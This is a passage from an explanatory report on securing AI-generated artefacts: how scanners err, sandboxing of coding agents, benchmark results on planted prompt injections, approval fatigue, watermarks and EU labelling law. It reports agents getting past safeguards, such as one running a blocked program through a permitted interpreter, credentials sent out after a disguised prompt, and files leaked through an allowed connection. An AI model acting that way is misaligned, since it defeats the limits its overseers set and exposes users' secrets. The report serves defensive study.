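False alarms: 0.02 × 9,950 = 199

Share of alarms that are right: 47.5 / 246.5 ≈ 19%

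About four in five alarms are therefore false. In general, if p is the share of artefacts that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if the scanner caught all 50 malicious artefacts, only 20% of its alarms would be correct. To make half of the alarms correct, the platform would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.48%.

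The platform could also run a second check on the flagged artefacts. Suppose a test run confirms 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the scanner's. About 53 alarms a day would remain, and 81% of them would be correct. But the platform would miss about seven malicious artefacts a day instead of two or three.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because so many of their samples are malicious. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, 69% of the Cisco scanner's alarms were correct, but more than half of the skills tested were malicious. With the same error rates, the platform in the example would get about 5,500 alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of them would be correct.

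### What no checker can decide

Some of these errors reflect a mathematical limit. Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 showing that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever deletes a file. The same limit applies to any question about what programs do if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

A perfect detector of file deletion cannot exist. If it did, we could take any program P that deletes nothing and write a new program that runs P and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file only if P finishes, so the detector would also show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

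Rice's theorem rules out a checker that takes any program and always gives the right answer. It still allows checkers that sometimes answer "unsure", checkers that give more false alarms in order to miss fewer problems, and reliable checks on restricted kinds of program. For example, the furniture shop's website could accept only a table of prices and a single discount instead of a free-form pricing script. A checker could then calculate every sale price and confirm that the discount applies once.

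Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether a settings file names an exact version of a package. Scanners often answer these questions best. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked a scanner's findings on MCP servers by hand. It found that 79% to 93% of warnings were right for problems with a narrow pattern in the text, compared with 17% to 24% for problems that depended on how the program later used a value. Better tools could raise the second figure, since the theorem doesn't set an error rate, but they can't make every such answer certain.

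### When intent is the difference

Even a perfect description of what a program does may not show whether it is malicious. A fake login page, for instance, can work just like the real one. Ji and colleagues tested their fake login pages by entering made-up passwords, and 38.7% of the pages that rendered stored them correctly. Honest login pages also have to process passwords, so passing this test shows that a page works but doesn't show whether it is malicious.

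The request may not reveal the intent either. Models without safety training produced pages that looked almost the same whether or not the request included the word "phishing". GPT-5 mostly produced generic login pages, and the brand's name appeared on only 2.7% to 22.9% of them, depending on the brand. A checker would find little wrong with such a page, and a criminal could add the name and logo later.

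Legitimate work can just as easily be mistaken for an attack. For example, a bank's own designer might use a website builder to try out a new login page. The draft would have the bank's name, its logo and a working password form at an address the bank doesn't own, as a phishing page would.

Telling a bank designer's login page from an impostor's takes facts from outside the page, such as who controls the account and where the form sends the password. A hosting platform has some of these facts and can remove a page if it learns more later. It could also ask anyone who publishes a password form under a well-known brand to prove control of the brand's real web address, for instance by placing a code there. This would take the bank's designer a few minutes and stop most impostors, but it wouldn't catch a login page that names no brand.

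## Limiting what an artefact can do when it runs

Checks on artefacts miss some harmful ones and flag many harmless ones, but containment doesn't have to tell them apart. A program that can't reach the customer list can't leak it, whether a criminal, a hidden instruction or a mistake would have caused the leak.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. The expected loss is the product of the two. Training and filters mainly reduce the chance of a failure, while containment reduces the damage.

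An exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026 shows why a low q is hard to guarantee. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work, and Claude sent out stored credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

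### Fixing a test in a sandbox

Suppose the furniture shop's pricing script applies the 20% discount twice, so an automated test fails. A developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent has to read the script, change it and run the test. It doesn't need access to the customer list or the internet, or permission to publish the website.

The harness starts by giving the agent a copy of the project, which the developer can throw away if the agent damages it. Ark, Valente's teaching agent, returns its work as a patch, a text file listing the lines to remove and add. A copy can still contain secrets, such as a database password in a settings file, so the harness should leave those out.

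Path restrictions limit which files the agent can read or change. The developer could make the pricing script writable and the test read-only, which would stop the agent from weakening the test to make it pass. Limits on writing are often stricter than limits on reading. For example, Codex's usual workspace setting restricts where the agent can write but lets it read most of the computer.

A fixed list of commands that permits only the test command would still let the agent run its own code, because the test runs the pricing script, which the agent has just rewritten. The sandbox therefore has to restrict everything a permitted command starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox that uses the operating system to apply file and network limits to commands and to any script or program they launch.

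Network limits and file limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent could send out any secret it can read, and if its file access were unlimited, it could change system files, escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Some tests need packages from the internet. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex can download specified packages during setup, before the agent starts. GitHub's cloud agent has a firewall with a list of permitted package sources, and adds a warning to the proposed change if the firewall blocks a request. Internally, OpenAI (2026) lets Codex contact expected addresses, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

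Data can leak through an address that a sandbox permits. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, and an outside researcher showed that files could be sent through that connection to a stranger's account even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, and recommends treating each permitted address as permission for everything the agent could do there.

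The agent needs no passwords to fix the test, but it may need permission to submit the result. Claude Code's web version keeps the real GitHub credential outside the sandbox and gives the agent a limited one. A separate program attaches the real credential only after checking that the agent is submitting to the permitted branch (a line of work kept apart from the rest of the project). Cowork's token covers a single session, and Anthropic can revoke it without locking out the user. Goel warns that such tokens require extra infrastructure and can complicate work if their permissions are too narrow.

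The last step is approval before publication. GitHub's agent can only propose a draft, which a person has to review and merge, and whoever asked the agent for the change can't approve it. By default, the project's build jobs don't run on the agent's code until someone with write access allows them. This prevents the agent from using a build job to do things its sandbox blocks, although an administrator can turn the protection off.

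None of this necessarily makes a model better behaved, since runtime rules in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment blocked forbidden calls without detectably reducing attempts.

### Generated web pages

Browsers have long run untrusted code, so they already have much of what is needed to contain a generated page. The main tool is a sandboxed iframe, which displays one page inside another and isolates them from each other.

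Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* describes an extension that lets tools return interactive pages, such as charts and forms, inside a chat program. Each page runs in a sandboxed iframe and can't read the chat program's own page, cookies or stored data. Anthropic's engineers used similar frames for Claude's generated pages in 2024 to protect the user's main Claude session, according to Willison's *How Anthropic built Artifacts*.

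The frame is usually combined with a Content Security Policy, a set of rules the browser applies to what a page may load or contact. In an example from W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3*, a company allows scripts from only one trusted address. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* requires two lists of addresses, one for those the page may contact and one for those it may load scripts, styles, images and fonts from. If the lists are empty, the page gets no outside connections. A chart of bench sales with the figures built in would work without any, while a page that tracks deliveries might need one.

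A hostile script might try to remove the rules from its own page. Willison (2026), in *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?*, found that scripts in Chromium and Firefox couldn't do this, even by replacing the whole document. The tests are reasonable evidence that the method works in those browsers, but they can't rule out future browser bugs.

An MCP page can still send messages to the chat and request tool calls through the chat program. The chat program has to check those requests, or the page could use them to do things the browser blocks it from doing directly.

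Isolation also can't remove secrets that the model has already put in the page. Pluto Security reports that nothing inspects the code of pages Claude generates before they are published. In its test, an agent published a page containing six fake credentials in a part that browsers don't display. Anyone with access to the page could have found them in its source. To keep its customer list out of a sales page, the furniture shop has to keep the list away from the agent.

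### HarnessSecurity-Bench

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such limits. The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, all running the same model, GLM-5.2, on 23 programming tasks. The tasks were legitimate, but the attackers had planted misleading material in places such as documentation, tool descriptions and web services. Over 2,500 runs, the researchers switched individual security settings on and off.

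Each task had checks that the requested work was done and separate checks for whether the attack succeeded, such as whether a protected file had changed or a secret had reached the attacker. The table gives the share of each kind of check that passed, so lower is better in the attack columns and higher is better in the task columns.

| Restriction | Attack checks, off | Attack checks, on | Task checks, off | Task checks, on |
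|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network, or approved addresses only | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Approved commands only | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Restricted paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Forbidden commands blocked | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Project marked as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Limits on outside (MCP) tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
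| Prompt-injection filter | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because each restriction had its own set of two to four tasks and some comparisons left out agents that lacked one of the two settings. The filter's row covers only gptme. The task columns count individual checks, so a fall from 90.9% to 66.4% doesn't mean a quarter of the tasks failed completely.

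Network limits nearly eliminated the attacks but also caused 162 task checks to fail, 161 of which involved connections that the job required. One task had to install packages from the internet, and the installation also triggered a hidden transfer of data to the attacker. Blocking the connection stopped both the installation and the transfer. A firewall that allowed connections only to the package source might have stopped the transfer without stopping the installation.

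Read-only mode reduced what the agent could do even more, and it prevented little because few of those attacks worked without it. It suits an agent that reviews code, but an agent that has to fix a test can't do so without editing files.

Blocking a list of forbidden commands improved the agent's work as well as its security. In some runs without the block, the attack made the agent spoil a report by copying a secret key into it. But such a list stops only the commands its author anticipated, so these results may not carry over to other attacks.

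Half of the attack checks still succeeded with the list of approved commands in place. In one run, Qwen Code's harness rejected a forbidden program, and the agent then ran it through a general-purpose interpreter that was on the list. Another run finished the same task without using the program.

The averages also hide large differences between products. Restricted paths reduced successful attack checks from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. Marking a project as untrusted caused no loss in four agents, but Gemini CLI would not start, which accounts for the entire loss in that row. A company therefore has to test a setting in the product it uses, because the setting's name is a poor guide to what it covers.

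Zhu and colleagues also tested a mode that approves every action automatically. It raised the task score from 77.1% to 95.4% and the attack score from 29.2% to 95.6%. With Claude Code, however, the task score fell by 0.8 points while the attack score rose from 43.3% to 100%.

The 29.2% figure is weak evidence about human approval, because a second language model reviewed the requests in those runs. How much that model let through also varied widely by agent. In Codex, 81.7% of attack checks still succeeded. In Qwen Code none did, but only half of the task checks passed.

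### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions tend to stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are presumably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to consider some requests more carefully.

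Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that judges each action in place of the user blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the classifier alone.

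The testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects, so the experiment may underestimate how careful developers are. Anthropic, which sells the product, also doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. Even so, the gap is large, and the decline over a session is hard to explain without fatigue.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running privileged commands and reading secrets. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risk didn't seem to make developers more careful, since the share was 70% among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who reported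 none. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. The sample wasn't representative, and the answers are the developers' own estimates.

Even an attentive reader would struggle to judge some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 incident reports, linked 105 of them to problems with user review. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. One example from the study is a request to run an ordinary-looking setup script, which can contain any code.

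Harnesses can make this worse by treating habitual approval as a lasting preference. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They advise against assuming that someone who has repeatedly approved an action wants to allow it permanently, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. They also want tools to distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent denied permission to delete a folder could look for another way to delete it.

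### Files that leave the sandbox

A sandbox controls a program only while the program is inside it, but most jobs are meant to produce something for use elsewhere. The developer will open the repaired pricing script in an editor, the build system will test it, and the shop's server will run it, all with more authority than the agent had. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that leading coding agents were vulnerable when software outside the sandbox read what they had made.

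Developers should therefore treat everything that leaves a sandbox as untrusted. For the repaired test, the harness could accept only a patch to the pricing script. Any change to an editor setting or a build step would need separate approval. A second sandbox, with no passwords or network access, could then rerun the test. A person would read the patch before it reaches the shop's server.

The same rule applies to notes that an agent keeps for itself. Anthropic warns that an agent reloads any hostile text in its saved memory every time it starts. It sees a similar danger where several agents work together, if the main agent trusts another agent's summary more than the web page behind it. An attacker may have influenced the summary too.

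A generated web page may be harmless in a frame that blocks network access. But according to the documentation for Plannotator, a tool for annotating documents, a page exported from Claude can contain scripts and network requests that become active when someone opens it elsewhere. Whoever exports such a page should keep the restrictions with it or open it in another isolated viewer.

Strict isolation can make it harder to notice when something goes wrong. Companies use security software to monitor staff computers for suspicious activity, but this software can't detect what happens inside the virtual machine that Anthropic's Cowork uses. Administrators can export records afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

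### Contained but misleading

Containment does very little to stop an artefact from misleading people. The chart that makes a 4% rise in bench sales look like 100% would be just as misleading in the strictest sandbox, and so would a fabricated video.

Limiting an artefact's network connections can help against fake login forms, because a form that can't connect to any outside address should have trouble sending the password to a thief. But a fraudster can host the form somewhere without such limits, and a page that only has to persuade someone to phone a number or transfer money doesn't need an outside connection.

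Isolation may even make a false page seem more credible if people take "safe to open" to mean "reliable". Plannotator notes that a convincing page can be wrong or selective, and that it can keep loading correctly after its contents are out of date. When outside visitors open a public page made with Claude Code, Anthropic shows them the label "Content is user-generated and unverified". The label is true, but it appears on accurate and misleading pages alike, so it can't help readers tell which figures to trust.

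### Strict defaults or fewer interruptions

The case for strict defaults is that many people never change a setting. Zhu and colleagues examined 40 coding agents and found 205 confirmed security mechanisms, 109 of which were off by default. Excluding automatic approval, which is safer when off, users had to turn on 83 of the remaining 175 (47%) themselves. A developer who has never heard of a hijacked agent has little reason to look for these protections.

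Supporters of fewer interruptions answer that people bypass limits that obstruct their work. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. If people soon switch off a strict default, it may protect them less than a moderate one they would have left on.

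Since August 2026, Anthropic has used its classifier by default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. It reports that business users who adopted this "auto mode" submit about 25% more code changes, although keener users may have adopted it first. Among sessions that its safety system flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

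Anthropic also cites an outside test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. The test is better evidence about OpenAI's similar feature, which reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. In a separate exercise with deliberately difficult attacks, Anthropic's classifier missed 7% even after improvements. An automatic reviewer can clearly be better than a tired person, but it too has to recognise harm, so it can't replace containment.

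Strict limits are often compatible with fewer interruptions. An agent can work freely inside a sandbox and ask permission only when it needs something outside it. Anthropic found that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. Fixing the pricing test would probably require no prompts until the patch was ready. Updating the shop's packages would need network access, so the developer could allow access to the package source for that job and revoke it afterwards.

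Someone still has to set the limits well. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules the participants wrote themselves blocked less unwanted behaviour than approval of each action or automatic review did. Vendors and administrators are therefore often better placed to set the outer limits, particularly for office workers who can't read commands. Anthropic took this approach with Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine and doesn't rely on users to judge each command.

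For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. Fewer approval prompts should help, but Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The approval request also has to be clear, because the shop's owner is more likely to catch a mistake in "change the price of 40 benches on the live website" than in the command that would do it.

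## Marking artefacts as made by AI

Containment can't stop a convincing article or photograph from misleading people, but a provenance mark (a watermark, signature or signed record) can at least identify who made it or how. Since August 2026, European law has required marks on much of what generative AI produces, but it exempts source code.

### Watermarks in text

A language model often has several equally good words to choose from, such as "sturdy" or "solid" for a bench, and normally picks one at random. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark instead bases the choice on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can check whether a text's word choices match it more often than expected by chance. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

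A simplified model shows how length and editing affect such a mark. Suppose that every choice is between two equally good words and that the key picks one of them. Unmarked text agrees with the key about half the time, while newly generated text always agrees. Let n be the number of choices in a passage and s the share that survive editing. The other choices still agree half the time by luck, so the expected number of agreements is

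sn + (1 − s)n/2 = n/2 + sn/2

Unmarked text would average n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The marked passage therefore exceeds that average by

z = (sn/2) / (√n/2) = s√n

standard deviations. A detector that requires a z of at least 4 would wrongly flag roughly one unmarked text in 30,000.

Replacing a word also disturbs the choices after it, because they depend on the preceding words. If the key uses four preceding words, a choice stays intact only if that word and the four before it are unchanged. Replacing 10% of the words at random then leaves 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the choices intact, and replacing 30% leaves about 17%.

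| Choices in the passage | z, no edits | z, 10% of words replaced | z, 30% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 11.8 | 3.4 |

Real choices are rarely this evenly balanced, so the table doesn't predict how well Claude's watermark survives. Anthropic expects the watermark to withstand light editing to some extent but not a complete rewrite, and gives no detection rates for either. The United Nations University also warns that paraphrasing and translation can weaken the mark, but considers false alarms on human writing less likely than people might expect.

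Some text leaves the model few choices of wording. A famous book has only one correct title, and a program may break if the model picks a different term. Code therefore carries less of the watermark than most prose, although its comments can carry some.

### Signed metadata and visible labels

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The AI company's software calculates a short fingerprint of the content and signs it with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the company issued the record and that the content hasn't changed since. Claude attaches such records to pictures in the C2PA format, which camera makers and photo editors also use. More than 6,000 members and affiliates had joined the C2PA effort by early 2026, but The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* calls adoption uneven.

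These records are easy to lose by accident. A screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata, and converting or re-saving a picture can also remove the metadata. An invisible watermark is more likely to survive because it consists of small changes to the pixels.

People can read visible labels without software. Sora's logo moved around the frame while a video played, and the EU now offers a free icon with the letters "AI". In user tests, versions of the icon with an added word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice than those without.

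| Mark | Who adds it | Who can read it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | The model, as it picks words | Anyone with access to the detector | Rewriting, short excerpts |
| Image watermark | The generator or a program that runs after it | Anyone with access to the detector | Heavy editing, deliberate removal |
| Signed metadata | The software that creates the file | Anyone with a suitable program | Screenshots, conversion, re-saving |
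| Visible label | The generator or the publisher | Anyone who sees the artefact | Cropping, removal tools |

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, anyone can use a free checker for signed files, but only approved organisations (such as regulators and fact-checkers) and some businesses can check text for the watermark.

### What happens when the logo disappears

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested whether three chatbots could recognise Sora videos with and without the visible logo. They generated 20 videos from false claims and removed the logo from a copy of each with a free online tool. They asked each chatbot whether each video was real and, separately, whether AI had generated it, which gave 40 answers per chatbot with the logo and 40 without. The table shows how often each chatbot failed to identify a video as AI-generated, counting refusals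 to answer as failures.

| Chatbot | Logo visible | Logo removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

The chatbots evidently relied heavily on the logo, and even the logo didn't always help. Grok attributed one video to "Sora News", which doesn't exist. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but the chatbots rarely told users about this limitation. ChatGPT mentioned it in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%.

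The test included no genuine videos, so it can't measure how often the chatbots would mistake real footage for a fake. It also provides little evidence about invisible marks, since none of the three companies claimed that its chatbot could read one in a Sora video.

Gemini did much better with pictures from Google's own generator, which carry an invisible SynthID watermark. It recognised all five after Chomnalez and Marchl removed the visible mark. Five successes are encouraging, but they are also consistent with a true detection rate as low as 48%. The removal tool targeted the visible mark, so the result doesn't show how well SynthID would withstand a deliberate attack.

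### Software signing

Software signing uses the same cryptography to answer a different question. It shows who published a program and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether AI wrote it. The publisher calculates a fingerprint H(p) of the program p and signs it with a private key:

σ = Sign(private key, H(p))

A computer that receives a program p′ calculates its fingerprint H(p′) and uses the publisher's public key to check it against the signature σ. If even one character has changed, the fingerprints differ and the check fails. A certificate connects the public key to the publisher's name.

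A valid signature doesn't show that a program is safe. If the furniture shop signs a pricing script that applies the discount twice, the signature will still be valid. A criminal can also sign malware under a real or invented company's name, or steal an honest publisher's key. An attacker who changes the program before the build system signs it may not need the key.

Some build systems also produce a signed record of the source code and steps used to build a program. This record can help detect a program built from the wrong source, but it won't reveal flaws in the source code itself.

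Software signing has the advantage that a computer can enforce it. Many phones refuse to install an app without a valid signature. A browser can't refuse unmarked photographs in the same way, because most genuine ones have no mark either. But enforcement depends on software that performs the check, and the coding agents in the Plugin4Shell case didn't perform it.

### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

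Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI systems under their own name (providers) to mark AI-made audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. People and organisations that use AI professionally (deployers) must visibly label deep fakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

Generative systems that were on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. The labelling duty had no such delay. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes the end of the grace period and the possible fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Providers don't have to mark output from before August.

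The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic reports around 190 signatories.

| Output | Marks required |
|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark |
| Text in a container, such as a PDF or an HTML file | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark |
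| Free-form text longer than 200 tokens | An invisible watermark |
| Free-form text shorter than 200 tokens | None |

One mark is enough for free-form text because it has nowhere to store metadata. The lower limit is 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The limit is there because watermarking harms the quality of writing only in very short texts, according to Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

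Providers also have to test whether their marks survive compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation, and printing and scanning. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate, and providers may rely on their own documented tests until the field has recognised benchmarks. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code while using marks of very different strength.

Anthropic now lists watermark support for older Claude models as well as new ones. It warns that for six of the older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the text watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

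### The exemption for source code

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt source code from the marking duty. The exemption covers programming, scripting, markup, query and configuration languages, as long as a computer is meant to interpret, compile or execute the content. Comments that form an integral part of the code are also exempt. The July 2026 version is final but not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

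The Commission has a separate exemption for output that is "strictly technical in nature", such as an engineering design. It applies only if a limited group of professionals inside the organisation will see the output and nobody intends to share it outside. Source code doesn't have to meet these conditions, so a program that a company sells to the public is also exempt.

The Commission reasons that Article 50 is meant to help people recognise synthetic content, and so doesn't target output that people aren't meant to perceive, interpret or act on. This fits a configuration file better than a change that a developer has to read and approve. Even so, the exemption probably does little harm to security. A developer who knew that a model wrote the pricing script still wouldn't know that it applies the discount twice, and exact code leaves little room for a watermark anyway.

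Investigators lose more from the lack of a reliable mark. Netcraft's analysts still have to infer from indirect clues whether AI built a phishing page. A reliable mark in the code would let them count AI-built pages more accurately, at least those made with tools whose makers follow the law.

The boundary between code and images can also be unclear. An SVG image is a text file in a markup language that describes the shapes a browser should draw, so it fits the definition of source code even though people see an image. Anthropic includes SVG among the files to which Claude attaches signed metadata.

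### A fake news page

Suppose that in December 2026 a rival company wants to ruin the garden furniture shop and uses an AI website builder to make a page that looks like a local newspaper. The page has a 500-word article claiming that the paint on the shop's benches has poisoned children, a photograph of an ambulance outside the shop, and a chart of invented hospital admissions. Nobody checks any of it before publication.

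The maker of the builder is the provider and has to mark the output, while the rival is the deployer and has to label it. The table shows how the Commission's guidelines and the Code apply to each part of the page.

| Part | Provider's invisible marks | Rival's visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Page code | None | None |
| Article text | A watermark, and perhaps signed metadata | Required |
| Photograph | A watermark and signed metadata | Required |
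| Chart | Depends on how the tool made it | Probably not required |

The page's code is the simplest part. HTML is a markup language, so the code is exempt however deceptive the page may be.

The article is harder, because its words are stored inside that HTML. The better reading is that it still needs a watermark. The exemption for markup could arguably cover those words too, but the exemption mentions only comments and context that belong to the code, and exempting text meant for human readers would defeat the purpose of the law. It is less clear whether the article also needs signed metadata, because the Code gives text inside an HTML file as an example of containerised text and text shown on a website as an example of free-form text, and the article is both.

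This uncertainty affects the metadata more than the watermark. Anthropic adds Claude's watermark as the model chooses its words, including in Claude Code, so the article would carry the watermark wherever the builder stored the text.

The rival has to label the article because it informs the public about consumer safety. The law makes an exception if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum for such a review, so a quick spelling check wouldn't qualify.

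The photograph is an image, so it needs both invisible marks. It is also a deep fake, which the Act defines as AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Under the guidelines, a plausible scene would be enough, and the rival's intentions don't matter. The invisible marks can't replace the visible label, because visitors must be able to recognise the deep fake without special tools.

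Whether the chart needs marks depends on how the tool made it. If an image generator drew it, the chart is an AI-generated image and needs both marks. If the model instead wrote a script that a plotting library turned into a picture, a regulator could reasonably decide either way. The Commission exempts the results of "simple data processing", such as a rendered frame, and drawing bars from a table of numbers seems similar. But the model invented the numbers, and the guidelines also require marks on content that an AI agent generates for people to see.

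If the script instead draws the chart in each visitor's browser, the builder never creates an image file to sign. The script is exempt as source code, and the guidelines exclude short data labels too, so the same false chart could have two marks or none, depending on which program drew it.

The chart probably isn't a deep fake, since the guidelines describe events as realistic scenes or situations, and a bar chart shows neither. A label at the top of the article might still alert visitors to the chart, but the rival may label only the parts that AI wrote.

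Someone who made the page for purely personal, non-professional reasons wouldn't have to label it, though the builder would still have to mark the output. A fraudster who regularly profits from such pages counts as a professional. A company that only hosts the page is neither provider nor deployer, so the Commission encourages it to preserve the marks but doesn't require it to. Correct labelling wouldn't make the page lawful, because the rules on defamation and misleading advertising still apply.

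### Who benefits from the marks

The rival is unlikely to label its own hoax. Invisible marks have an advantage here because the provider adds them without the publisher's cooperation. A fact-checker who finds one in the photograph has strong evidence that no newspaper photographer took the picture. The Code guarantees fact-checkers, media organisations and independent researchers free access to providers' detectors for this kind of work. Large online platforms can use the same marks to label posts automatically.

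Marking also helps honest publishers. A furniture shop that illustrates its catalogue with generated pictures can disclose this in a standard way, and a newspaper can keep the camera's signed records with its photographs. But Uuk relays a Cambridge researcher's comment that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made something, so even honest publishers may prefer not to show the mark.

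The main weakness of marking is that people can deliberately remove the marks. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that a developer has released a tool that he says strips Claude's text watermark. He says he made it because he dislikes Anthropic's method and that he doesn't want to enable fraud, but fraudsters could use the tool too. They could also choose a generator that adds no marks. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but someone who runs one on their own computer may be able to switch the marking off.

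For this reason, the lack of a mark is weak evidence that something is genuine. Suppose that half of 1,000 photographs are AI-made and that 60% of those still have a readable mark. A detector would identify 300 AI-made photographs. Of the remaining 700, 200 would also be AI-made, or about 29%. That share would probably be higher among photographs chosen to deceive, because their makers have the most reason to remove the mark.

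A mark can also mislead people when it is present. Claude's watermark appears in its translations because the model chooses every word, even though the Commission doesn't require marks on translations. A journalist's true report in Spanish could therefore have a watermark in its English version, while a hoax typed by hand would have none. Someone might also add an AI mark to a genuine photograph to discredit it. The Code requires providers to test how well their systems resist copied or altered marks.

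The Code acknowledges that labels show where an artefact came from, not whether to trust it. A correct AI label wouldn't make the shop's distorted sales chart any less misleading. Readers could become less careful with unmarked charts if they learned to associate the label with falsehood.

Checking for marks will also remain awkward for some time, because a fact-checker with an unfamiliar picture may have to try one company's detector after another. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signal in the picture that identifies the right detector.
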